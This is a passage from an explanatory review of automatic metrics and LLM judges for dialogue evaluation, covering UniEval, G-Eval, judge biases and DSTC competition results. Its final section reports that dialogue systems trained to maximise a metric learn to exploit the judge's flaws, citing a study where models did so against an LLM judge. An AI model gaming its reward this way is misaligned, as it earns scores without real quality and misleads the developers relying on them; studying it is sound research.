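An average engagingness of 14.5 is possible only if replies average more than 14 sentences. For four of the five sizes, UniEval's overall score fell by about half or more after training that greatly improved the GPT-4 ratings. Across all replies, the overall score correlated at 0.995 with engagingness and −0.13 with naturalness. The researchers left engagingness out of their main results because it has no upper limit. Dividing the engagingness sum by the number of sentences would remove the direct reward for length, but would also change the metric that Zhong and colleagues tested.

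UniEval gave high coherence scores to replies that Themis, a language model trained to rate text, rated poorly. Across three collections, the largest model averaged 0.89 out of 1 for coherence before the extra training, but Themis gave its replies only 1.3 out of 5 for maintaining the context. After the training, UniEval gave the 410-million and 6.9-billion models almost the same coherence scores, 0.95 and 0.96, while their Themis ratings were 3.1 and 4.3. This pattern would be expected if UniEval mainly checks the topic, but no human ratings were available to confirm that Themis was right.

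Chen, Babkin and colleagues read five to ten of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies for each measure and judged UniEval broadly reliable, but they found a few clearly incoherent replies with high scores. UniEval does not explain its answers, a limitation that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer who finds such a reply cannot tell from the metric what went wrong. Even so, Hugging Face's *unieval-dialog* page lists 10,478 downloads of the dialogue version in one month, though many may be automated.

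## Large language models as judges of replies

UniEval had to learn from general questions and pseudo data before it could score a reply, but a large language model can score one without special training. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and the quality to judge, adds the conversation and the reply, and asks for a score. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the text generation papers it examined, fewer than 1% of those from before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025.

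### From a prompt to a score

The best-known early design is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tested with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its prompt has four parts:

- an introduction to the task
- a definition of the quality and its scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5
- a list of steps for judging that quality
- the text to be scored, followed by a form with a blank for the score

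The language model writes the list of steps itself, based on the first two parts. GPT-4's steps for judging the coherence of a news summary were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score.

The number that the model writes in the blank is a crude measure. Models often give most texts the same score, such as 3, and they tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it:

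score = Σ p(s) × s

In this invented example, the most probable score is 3 for both replies, but the weighted scores differ.

| Reply | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.65 |

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers asked it for each score 20 times and used the frequency of each answer instead. For reply B, an average of 20 answers would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish B from A but too large to distinguish two replies whose scores differ by 0.1.

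Liu, Iter and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method on news summaries. Weighting by probability raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. It lowered GPT-4's Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. The researchers attribute this drop to the whole-number scores used without weighting, which leave many pairs of summaries tied. A tie counts neither for nor against the judge, so many close pairs don't affect the unweighted result. Without the list of steps, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation was 0.500.

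A judge can also choose between two replies instead of scoring each one. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on training language models, used GPT-4 Turbo this way. The prompt contains a conversation, two replies and an instruction to choose the reply that is safer and more helpful without being needlessly long. The model writes a short justification and ends with 1 or 2, so a program can read the choice from the last character.

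Pairwise choices avoid the problem of what a score of 3 means, but they do not show whether either reply is good. They also take more work, since comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 choices per context, while scoring the systems takes ten judgements. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) uses both methods. GPT-4 scored AI therapists on empathy, logical coherence and guidance, and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers hired two psychotherapists for the human evaluation.

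*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) combines direct scoring and pairwise comparison in one score. The judge compares the new text with five synthetic examples, one for each score from 1 to 5, and answers "better", "worse" or "similar" each time. The probabilities of these answers determine each score's weight in the final average.

Judges can also point out faults, which UniEval cannot do. In *OpeNLGauge*, five openly available language models each mark faulty passages, explain the faults, rate how serious they are, and give an overall score. The final score is the average of the five, and a sixth model merges the explanations. Because language models tend to confuse one quality with another, the prompt requires at least one marked error for any score below the maximum. In one example, the judge marks the opening words "According to the summary provided"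 as a fault in conciseness.

### G-Eval on Topical-Chat

Liu, Iter and colleagues tested G-Eval on the Topical-Chat replies that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected ratings for. They conclude that it does substantially better than all earlier metrics, but their figures for UniEval are much lower than those in UniEval's own paper. The table gives both sets of figures, which the two papers label as Spearman correlations.

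| Metric | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| UniEval, in the G-Eval paper | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
| UniEval, in its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

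As in *OpeNLGauge*, the lower UniEval figures are probably Kendall correlations in a Spearman column. If so, G-Eval's lead over UniEval in Spearman correlation shrinks from 0.171 to 0.011, which is too small to confirm with about 300 replies. G-Eval still clearly beats USR and matches UniEval without training on Topical-Chat.

GPT-4 did hardly better than GPT-3.5, which the researchers take as a sign that the benchmark is relatively easy. But on groundedness, both scored far below the 0.79 estimated for one more human rater. The benchmark's age is a better reason to distrust it. A judge can do well on it, as USR can, just by scoring human replies above those of a neural network from 2020, and that ability would be little help in comparing two recent chatbots.

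### Checklists for spoken dialogue

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on replies from newer systems. Its benchmark has 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns. Contributors talked to a dialogue system until it made a clear mistake, such as forgetting an instruction, and then wrote a checklist for the reply it should have given. The checklists contain 1,712 yes-or-no items, one of which requires that the reply not mention leather products.

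The standard of comparison was a group of human annotators, who used the same checklists to grade replies from GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge graded the items too, with these results:

| Judge | Kappa with human grades |
|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.811 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.765 |

Kappa equals the Pearson correlation when the judge and the annotators approve the same share of items, so these figures can be compared with the correlations on Topical-Chat, and they are far higher. But the task is much narrower, because whether a reply mentions leather is nearly a matter of fact and rating how engaging it is depends partly on taste. The test shows that a judge can apply a checklist much as people do, but it doesn't show that the checklist covers everything that makes a reply good.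 Contributors were told to leave out general requirements of conversation, and the judge reads only the text of the reply, so it cannot take into account whether the voice sounds bored or hurried.

Small error rates on single items also add up. A reply passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and there are about 3.8 items per conversation. Gosai and colleagues report that their judge agrees with human graders 93% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would grade every item correctly for only about 76% of replies.

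### Whether an unprompted suggestion helps

The kind of question an LLM judge is asked makes a visible difference within a single study. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates assistants that handle several linked tasks, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a dinner that has to start after the flight lands. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 1,000 test dialogues. An LLM judge decides, for instance, whether one task depends on another and whether an unprompted reminder or suggestion was useful. One of the paper's authors checked 2,880 of these decisions by hand.

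| Decision | Number checked | Agreement with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Has the status of a task changed? | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Does one task depend on another? | 650 | 96.8% |
| Does the context support the unprompted action? | 190 | 95.3% |
| Is the unprompted action beneficial? | 190 | 81.6% |
| All decisions | 2,880 | 94.0% |

The overall figure of 94.0% mostly reflects the first row, which contains almost two thirds of the decisions. For beneficial actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 87%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

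These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The judge gave credit to about 60% of unprompted actions. If the judge and the auditor each called 60% of actions beneficial, they would agree on 52% by chance, and 81.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.62, well below the 0.87 for spoken dialogue.

Because there was only one auditor, the lower agreement does not show that the judge is wrong. Two people might also disagree about whether a reminder is helpful or annoying. Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues call the question subjective and advise interpreting the score with caution.

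LLM judges also agree with human raters more on some qualities than others when they rate other kinds of text. Yang and colleagues collected comparisons of LLM and human ratings from 70 papers on text generation. Agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower, with wide variation between studies. One likely reason is that recent systems seldom write ungrammatical or muddled sentences, so ratings for these qualities vary little, as they did for understandability in PersonaChat.

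### A disagreement without a human standard

*When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the ordinary Llama 2 chat model, as a medical assistant, with a version trained further on 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The further-trained model scored higher on overlap metrics, but GPT-4, which rated answers from 1 to 5, gave the original slightly higher scores.

| Measure | Original | With medical training |
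|---|---|---|
| *84 conversations* | | |
| BLEU | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.206 |
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| *20 questions, scored by GPT-4* | | |
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The GPT-4 results are too weak to support Sun and colleagues' description of this as a profound disagreement. None of the four differences is statistically significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.40. With only 20 questions, the results can't show whether the medical training improved the answers somewhat, made them slightly worse or had no effect.

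The overlap scores are not conclusive either, because ChatGPT wrote both the training conversations and the reference answers. A model trained on those conversations learns ChatGPT's phrasing, which raises its overlap with the references whether or not its medical advice improves. No doctor rated the answers, so the study cannot show which measure was more accurate. Sun and colleagues conclude that medical experts need to check such systems.

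### Length, order and the judge's own style

Longer replies often get higher scores. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, the share of checklist items a system met rose almost linearly with the average length of its replies. Gosai and colleagues had tried to prevent this by including items that forbid certain content. They also read replies from Google's Gemini models, which scored highest, and found no evidence that wordiness was the main reason for the high scores.

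Comparing systems cannot show whether a judge rewards length or quality, since better systems may also write longer replies. A more direct test would add redundant sentences to a reply and grade it again. Even if length inflated the scores, the cause might be the checklist rather than the judge, because a long reply has more chances to include each required point. Human graders using the same checklist would then give the same extra credit, so their high agreement with the judge would not reveal the problem.

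In pairwise comparisons, the judge may favour a reply because of its position. *Unified Preference Optimization* therefore puts the two replies in random order. Suppose a judge picks the first reply in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and in the rest picks the better system's reply 80% of the time. The better system would win 86% of comparisons if its replies always came first, 56% if they always came second, and 71% if the order were random. Random order thus stops position from favouring either system, but it makes them look closer than they would without the bias, when the better system would win 80%. Presenting every pair in both orders would show which choices depend on position, but would require twice as many judgements.

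A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Liu, Iter and colleagues tested this with news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even where people had preferred the human ones, though the differences were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4 out of 5. The researchers suggest that a language model may apply the same criteria when it judges as when it writes. They also note that people agreed very little on which summaries were better, so their preferences are a weak standard. Still, a developer who trains a dialogue system on a judge's scores could reinforce such a bias.

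One precaution is to use a judge from another family of models. When Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues replaced their default judge with Qwen3-32B, their evaluation system's four main scores changed by between −3.4 and +1.0 percentage points. Three of the four fell, which may mean the default judge was slightly generous, but two judges can also differ for other reasons. Gosai and colleagues did not use any of the systems under test as judges. Their judge, o4 Mini, comes from OpenAI, which also made several of the systems, so it could still be biased toward that family's style. The results show no obvious sign of this, since OpenAI's systems passed at most 25% of the conversations and the best Gemini model passed 55%.

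### Whether a judge still needs a reference

LLM judges can work without a reference, but having one may still help. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for writing tasks, not dialogue. Thirty-six people with a background in writing rated texts by language models. The researchers then gave an LLM judge pairs of these texts and counted how often it gave the higher score to the text people had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

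| Task | Full prompt | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Write from an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Write from a short instruction | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Removing the reference, which was usually a professional text, lowered the judge's accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Removing the rubric, which describes what to look for, lowered it by 15 points. In the last task, accuracy fell from 92% to 56% without the reference, little better than guessing. Judging by the percentages, each task probably had only about 50 pairs, but a fall that large is clear even in a small sample.

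The size of that fall is surprising, because a short instruction allows many different texts, and overlap metrics do worst in such cases. The judge may have used the professional text as an example of good writing rather than as the only correct answer. Without that example, two competent drafts could be hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In conversation, a reference could still mislead a judge. If the reference accepts an invitation to the cinema, the judge might mark down a polite refusal. A prompt can include an instruction to accept other answers, which is not possible with BLEU, but the judge may not follow it reliably.

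As a compromise, the checklists in *Audio MultiChallenge* contain the essential points of an ideal reply but not its wording, so different replies can pass. For the cinema invitation, an item could require the reply to answer the suggestion, which both the acceptance and the refusal would do. The disadvantage is that a person has to write a new checklist for every context, just as with references.

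### How often researchers check the judge

BLEU is still the most common automatic metric in papers on dialogue, according to Yang and colleagues, who collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025 and studied 3,334 of them that deal with generating text. ROUGE and BERTScore dominate in summarisation. Across all tasks, about 95% of papers use some automatic metric, and most papers that use an LLM judge use it alongside the older metrics.

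Researchers also seldom say which quality a metric is meant to measure. In a sample of 50 papers, they did so in only 21–36% of the mentions of an automatic metric. The range reflects differences between the two people who checked the papers.

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract this information, so their study depends on a method similar to the one it examines. But they checked it against human readers, and the final answers on whether a paper used an LLM judge matched the readers' answers for 95% of 110 papers.

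Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the period, and in 2025 it was less common than LLM judges. However, after adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so the decline doesn't mean that researchers who adopt a judge stop asking people.

Of the 679 papers that used a language model as a judge, only 254 (37%) checked it against human ratings. Yang and colleagues also give the figure as under 8%, but that is a share of all papers, including those that used no judge. They report that 46% of papers in 2025 used a judge and 16% checked one against human ratings, so about a third of the papers that used a judge checked it.

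Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but did not compare their results. In about three quarters of these, the judge and the raters assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have measured agreement without collecting more ratings.

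## The same metrics compared across many datasets

Designers usually test a new metric on one or two datasets, often ones they collected themselves. In 2021, Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten sets of rated conversations. LLM judges had not yet come into use, so the study covers overlap metrics and trained scorers.

### Rankings that change with the data

The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations for five of the metrics on four datasets. The Topical-Chat replies are the ones Mehri and Eskenazi's raters scored. The ConvAI2 and DailyDialog ratings come from the paper that introduced GRADE, a BERT-based metric that also tracks how topics change during a conversation. ConvAI2 is a version of PersonaChat. DSTC6 contains replies to Twitter conversations from the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research competition.

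| Metric | Topical-Chat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | DSTC6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| RUBER | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Number of replies | 300 | 600 | 300 | 40,000 |

USR is the best of the five metrics on Topical-Chat and ConvAI2, but its scores have almost no relation to the human ratings on DailyDialog, and it does worse than BLEU-4 on DSTC6. METEOR's correlation with the ratings drops from 0.39 on Topical-Chat to 0.01 on DailyDialog.

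The DailyDialog sample has only 300 replies, so USR's true correlation there could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.17. The DSTC6 figures are far more precise, but whether USR beats BLEU-4 there depends on which correlation coefficient is used. USR's Pearson correlation is 0.18, compared with 0.13 for BLEU-4. METEOR beats USR on either coefficient.

Rating noise explains little of the DailyDialog result. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021), an overview of a later competition, reports that individual raters correlated at 0.42 on this dataset and that eight to ten people rated each reply. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.93.

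### Why a metric succeeds on one dataset and fails on another

One cause Yeh and colleagues propose is that metrics do best on data like their training data. MAUDE, a metric trained on PersonaChat, fits this explanation well. Its Spearman correlation is 0.30 on both PersonaChat and ConvAI2, but 0.08 on Topical-Chat and −0.07 on DailyDialog. Designers may also choose a metric's structure and settings to suit one dataset, which would further improve its results there.

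In other results, metrics did better on datasets they were not trained on. Yeh and colleagues trained RUBER and BERT-RUBER themselves on DailyDialog conversations, because no trained versions were available. Both metrics did worse on DailyDialog than on any of the other three datasets. The USR model in their study was trained on Topical-Chat but did better on ConvAI2.

Yeh and colleagues also suggest that overlap metrics mainly detect plainly bad replies, as Novikova and colleagues had found for hotel and restaurant sentences. The Topical-Chat and DSTC6 replies came from fairly simple systems, while GRADE's designers used stronger ones, including DialoGPT and BERT-based retrieval. Telling the stronger systems' replies apart requires more understanding of the context, and METEOR did much worse on them. BERTScore also fell, from 0.33 on Topical-Chat to 0.22 on ConvAI2 and 0.10 on DailyDialog.

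Strong systems are harder for every kind of metric to rank, because their replies differ less in quality. If a metric's errors stay the same size while the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A metric with a correlation of 0.60 on a mixed set of replies would therefore reach only 0.35 on a set with half the spread, even though it is just as accurate.

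The clearest evidence that the replies matter more than the topic comes from three sets of ratings that all use DailyDialog conversations. The designers of three different metrics collected them. The Spearman correlations were:

| Metric | GRADE's ratings | PredictiveEngage's ratings | HolisticEval's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| USL-H | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GRADE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
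| DEB | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

USR reached 0.64 and 0.65 on two other sets of the same kind of conversation, so unfamiliar topics cannot explain its 0.06. The machine replies in those two sets came from an older type of network, and PredictiveEngage's set also includes human replies, which makes good replies easier to tell from bad ones. The raters' instructions may also have differed. HolisticEval's raters, for example, judged only how well a reply fitted its context.

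USR's correlation also varied with the type of dialogue system. It was 0.42 for retrieved replies but only 0.15 for generated ones. Mehri and Eskenazi's warning about retrieval systems would suggest the opposite.

A developer can reduce the risk of picking the wrong metric by combining several. A plain average of all the metrics reached 0.47 on Topical-Chat, 0.56 on ConvAI2 and 0.27 on DSTC6, but only 0.15 on DailyDialog, where BLEU-4 alone scored higher.

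### From single replies to whole conversations

Two of the ten datasets contain ratings of entire conversations. FED has 125 conversations, some between two people and the rest between a person and either Meena or Mitsuku, both chatbots. DSTC9 has 2,200 between people and a range of newer systems. Metrics built to score single replies were almost useless on both datasets.

| Metric | Designed for | FED | DSTC9 |
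|---|---|---|---|
| USR | Single replies | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| GRADE | Single replies | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| DEB | Single replies | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| USL-H | Single replies | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| FED | Whole conversations | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| DynaEval | Whole conversations | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A metric that scores one reply at a time will miss it when a chatbot repeats itself or contradicts something it said ten turns earlier, because each reply can still suit the line before it. Most of the BERT-based metrics also became less accurate as the context grew. Context averages 87 words in the FED conversations, compared with 23 in ConvAI2.

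DynaEval represents the links between turns as a graph and learns to tell real conversations from damaged ones. The FED metric, which shares its name with the dataset, measures the probability DialoGPT assigns to certain follow-up remarks. Both use the whole conversation, which helped on the FED data but hardly at all on DSTC9. The FlowScore metric had the best Spearman correlation on DSTC9, at only 0.14, and had no correlation with the ratings on FED.

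### Rankings of only a few systems

Yeh and colleagues found much higher correlations at the system level, but several of their datasets contain very few systems. GRADE's DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues sets have two each. With two systems, a metric can only rank the pair correctly or incorrectly, so the correlation must be +1 or −1.

On DailyDialog, nine of the 22 metrics scored +1 and thirteen scored −1, close to the split expected by chance. On Empathetic Dialogues, 19 scored +1. ADEM scored a perfect +1 on both datasets, although its turn-level Spearman correlations were 0.07 and −0.03. RUBER scored −1 on one dataset and +1 on the other, although its turn-level correlations were slightly below zero on both.

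Comparing slightly more systems does not help much. A random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect with four systems and a 1 in 120 chance with five. USR's reported system-level correlation of 1.0 comes from ranking five sources of replies on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat.

A correct ranking is easier to get by luck than those odds suggest, because one source in each set is human and got much higher ratings than the machines. On Topical-Chat, a metric that can only separate human replies from machine ones will rank the human source first, and then has a one in 24 chance of ordering the other four correctly. On PersonaChat, which has three machine sources, the chance is one in six.

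When Yeh and colleagues repeated the calculation, USR's system-level correlation was 1.0 on PersonaChat but 0.90 on Topical-Chat, where it ranked two adjacent systems in the wrong order. BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore also scored 0.90 on Topical-Chat, and RUBER scored 1.0. System-level correlation on Topical-Chat is therefore no reason to prefer USR to BLEU.

Testing many metrics makes a perfect score even more likely. If 23 metrics ranked PersonaChat's four sources independently and at random, the chance of at least one perfect ranking would be about 62%. Six metrics ranked them perfectly, compared with about one expected by chance. The metrics as a group evidently carry some information about quality, but any single perfect score could be luck.

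DSTC6 and DSTC9 have more systems and give more useful results. Yeh and colleagues list 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9. They probably swapped these numbers, because their table marks a correlation of 0.57 on DSTC9 as not statistically significant, which would be true with 11 systems but not with 20.

On DSTC6, BERTScore had the highest turn-level Spearman correlation, 0.34, but only 0.27 at the system level. METEOR fell from 0.32 to 0.08, while GRADE rose from 0.12 to 0.61. A metric that is better on single replies can be worse at ranking systems because averaging its scores does not remove bias. On DSTC9, averaging raised FlowScore's correlation from 0.14 for conversations to 0.90 for systems, though with 11 systems the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.65 to 0.97.

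### Hidden test data in DSTC10

Designers can also adjust a metric until it does well on public datasets. The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge, DSTC10, tested for this. Nine teams could tune their metrics on 14 public datasets, but the organisers ranked them on five that the teams had not seen. They also banned training directly on human quality ratings, because metrics trained that way easily overfit. The figures are average Spearman correlations for the baseline and six of the teams, reported by Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues.

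| Team | 14 development datasets | 5 hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Team 5 (winner) | 0.389 | 0.296 |
| Team 8 | 0.394 | 0.282 |
| Team 1 | 0.337 | 0.278 |
| Team 9 | 0.314 | 0.269 |
| Team 6 | 0.392 | 0.269 |
| Team 7 | 0.522 | 0.023 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.137 | 0.184 |

All nine teams did worse on the hidden data, but the baseline, which no team had tuned, did better on it. The hidden data therefore cannot simply have been harder. The organisers attribute the teams' drop to differences between the two groups of datasets.

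Team 7 went from first place to last. Overfitting is the most obvious explanation, but it may not be the whole one. Team 7 scored 0.76 on a development set of PersonaChat conversations but 0.03 on a hidden set from the same source. Even a badly overfitted metric would normally keep some of its accuracy on such similar data, so a technical error in the submission is also possible.

The winning team describes its metric in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), *MME-CRS*. It combines separate scores for fluency, relevance, the flow of topics, engagement and specificity. The team did not choose the weights by hand. For each quality that people had rated, it measured how well every score correlated with the ratings, set negative correlations to zero, and gave each score the weight

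w = S^d / ΣS^d

where S is the correlation and the sum runs over all the scores. Suppose two scores correlate with the ratings at 0.4 and 0.2. With d = 1, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33. With d = 2, they are 0.80 and 0.20, so a larger d favours the better score. The team then averaged the weights over the development datasets.

The best submission used d = 2 throughout and reached 0.310. The organisers' figure of 0.296 matches another of the team's submissions, for which the team chose d separately for each quality and dataset. In this case, tuning more closely to the development data did not improve results on new data.

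Relevance contributed most to the metric's performance. Without both the relevance and topic scores, the average fell from 0.310 to 0.111, while removing specificity alone lowered it by less than 0.001. The metric also predicted ratings of relevance much better than ratings of grammar. On the two largest hidden datasets, its correlations were 0.45 and 0.55 for relevance, and 0.09 and 0.22 for grammar. Some of the replies in those two datasets are random lines, which are easy to detect with a relevance score.

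### Agreement among 1,750 systems

Even the larger competitions compare a few dozen systems at most. To get more, Khayrallah and colleagues trained 1,750 small dialogue systems on DailyDialog, varying settings such as vocabulary size and the method of choosing words. The resulting dataset, MMSMR, also includes replies from six openly available language models. Khayrallah and colleagues measured how well the metrics agree with one another, but did not collect human ratings of the replies.

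Agreement between the metrics was clearly weaker among the best systems than among all systems. On a set of hand-written prompts, 48% of systems were in the top tenth according to at least one metric. With perfect agreement, the figure would have been 10%. A researcher who tries enough metrics therefore has a good chance of finding one that places a given system near the top.

Part of the drop in agreement comes from the definition of "best", which covers any system in the top 1% on at least one metric. Suppose two metrics are unrelated. A system that scores poorly on the first can enter the group only by scoring very well on the second, so the two metrics will seem to disagree within the group. This could account for some of the negative correlations that Khayrallah and colleagues found. But the narrower range of quality would lower agreement under any definition, and they cite similar results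 for human ratings in machine translation and text simplification. This is a problem for developers, who usually have to choose between two good versions of a chatbot.

### LLM judges on the same datasets

*LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) tested an LLM judge on many of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues had used. One prompt asks Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to score a reply from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. The table compares Claude's turn-level Spearman correlations with those of the best older metric in the paper's comparison.

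| Dataset | Best older metric | LLM-Eval | LLM-Eval with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.42 (USR) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| PersonaChat | 0.52 (USL-H) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.57 (GRADE) | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DailyDialog | 0.36 (DEB) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.40 (DEB) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| DSTC6 | 0.34 (BERTScore) | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The judge's main advantage is consistency. Without a reference, it beats the best older metric on four of the six datasets, though often by little. But the best older metric varies by dataset, with five different ones in the second column, so a developer with new data would not know which to choose. On average, LLM-Eval reached 0.47, compared with 0.30 for USR and 0.17 for BLEU-4.

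Adding a reference reply raised the correlation on DSTC6 and PersonaChat but lowered it on ConvAI2 from 0.60 to 0.44. Lin and Chen also ran the judge on the hidden DSTC10 data, where its correlation averaged 0.38, above the winning team's 0.31. On whole conversations, the correlation was 0.71 on FED but only 0.17 on DSTC9. Very different methods all do badly on DSTC9, so noisy ratings may be part of the reason.

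*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) reports a smaller comparison, in which two people and two language models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated replies to 20 ConvAI2 dialogues. The human and model ratings agreed closely with each other but not with BLEU, ROUGE-L or F-1. The study adds only modest support because it covers so few dialogues and one of its authors was a rater.

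### Newer chatbots in DSTC11 and DSTC12

Most of these datasets contain replies from systems that are now obsolete. The eleventh challenge, DSTC11, added conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. The winning team combined trained scorers with scores from ChatGPT (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*). For single replies in English, Chinese and Spanish, its average Spearman correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The baseline combines a reply's similarity to the previous line with the probability a language model gives the reply.

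For whole conversations, the winner led the baseline by 0.69 to 0.50. The organisers weighted the three languages equally, although the Spanish test set had only three conversations, on which both metrics scored 0.808. Without Spanish, the averages are 0.62 and 0.35. In a separate test on 59 paraphrased English conversations, the baseline came first with 0.48, and the winning team scored 0.30. Small test sets cause the same problem here as small numbers of systems do.

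DSTC12 switched entirely to evaluating whole conversations. Students chatted with six chatbots in late 2024, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rated their own conversations on ten qualities. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 120 of these conversations. Metrics could use only open language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, a simple prompt for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, came first with an average correlation of 0.168. The two competing teams reached 0.150 and 0.136.

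Even these low figures overstate how well the metrics did, because the organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged, in case a team had reversed a scale by mistake. But the baseline's prompt is a plain question about whether the chatbot seems trustworthy, and its trust scores still had a correlation of −0.11 with the students' ratings. With the minus signs kept, the baseline would average 0.12, and the two teams would change places, with 0.06 and 0.09.

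The metrics did better on the overall rating, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.38. But all of them ranked the chatbot from the company Mistral much higher than the students did, so combining them would not have corrected the error. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this error caused much of the drop from the development data to the test data.

Because of the limit on model size, these results don't show how much better a larger judge would have done. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested larger judges, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 600 new conversations in six languages. Language models played both the user and the chatbot, and people with a background in linguistics marked the chatbot's faults and gave overall ratings. OpenAI's o3 agreed most closely with those ratings. All the judges recognised faultless conversations about as well as people did, and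 most were nearly as good as people at spotting factual errors and repetition.

The judges did much worse on lack of empathy and lack of common sense. Even the best had an F1 score below 0.4 on these faults, so they missed many real cases, raised many false alarms, or both. The true gap may be larger, because GPT-4.1 helped select the conversations, and faults it overlooked were less likely to get into the test.

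## When a dialogue system is trained to maximise the metric

Researchers usually test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of replies from systems that never used it in training. The correlation shows how well the metric ranks ordinary replies, but not which reply would score highest. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 over 1,000 replies, but the metric gives its highest score to any reply that repeats the context. If none of the 1,000 replies does this, the flaw doesn't affect the correlation.

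Training a dialogue system to maximise a metric exposes flaws in the metric, because it makes high-scoring replies more common, even if they were rare at first. A metric's accuracy on ordinary output is a poor guide to whether the system will learn to exploit those flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two LLM judges on mathematics problems. Models trained against the more accurate judge exploited it in all three runs, while those trained against the less accurate judge did so in only one.

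### Copying, stock replies and templates

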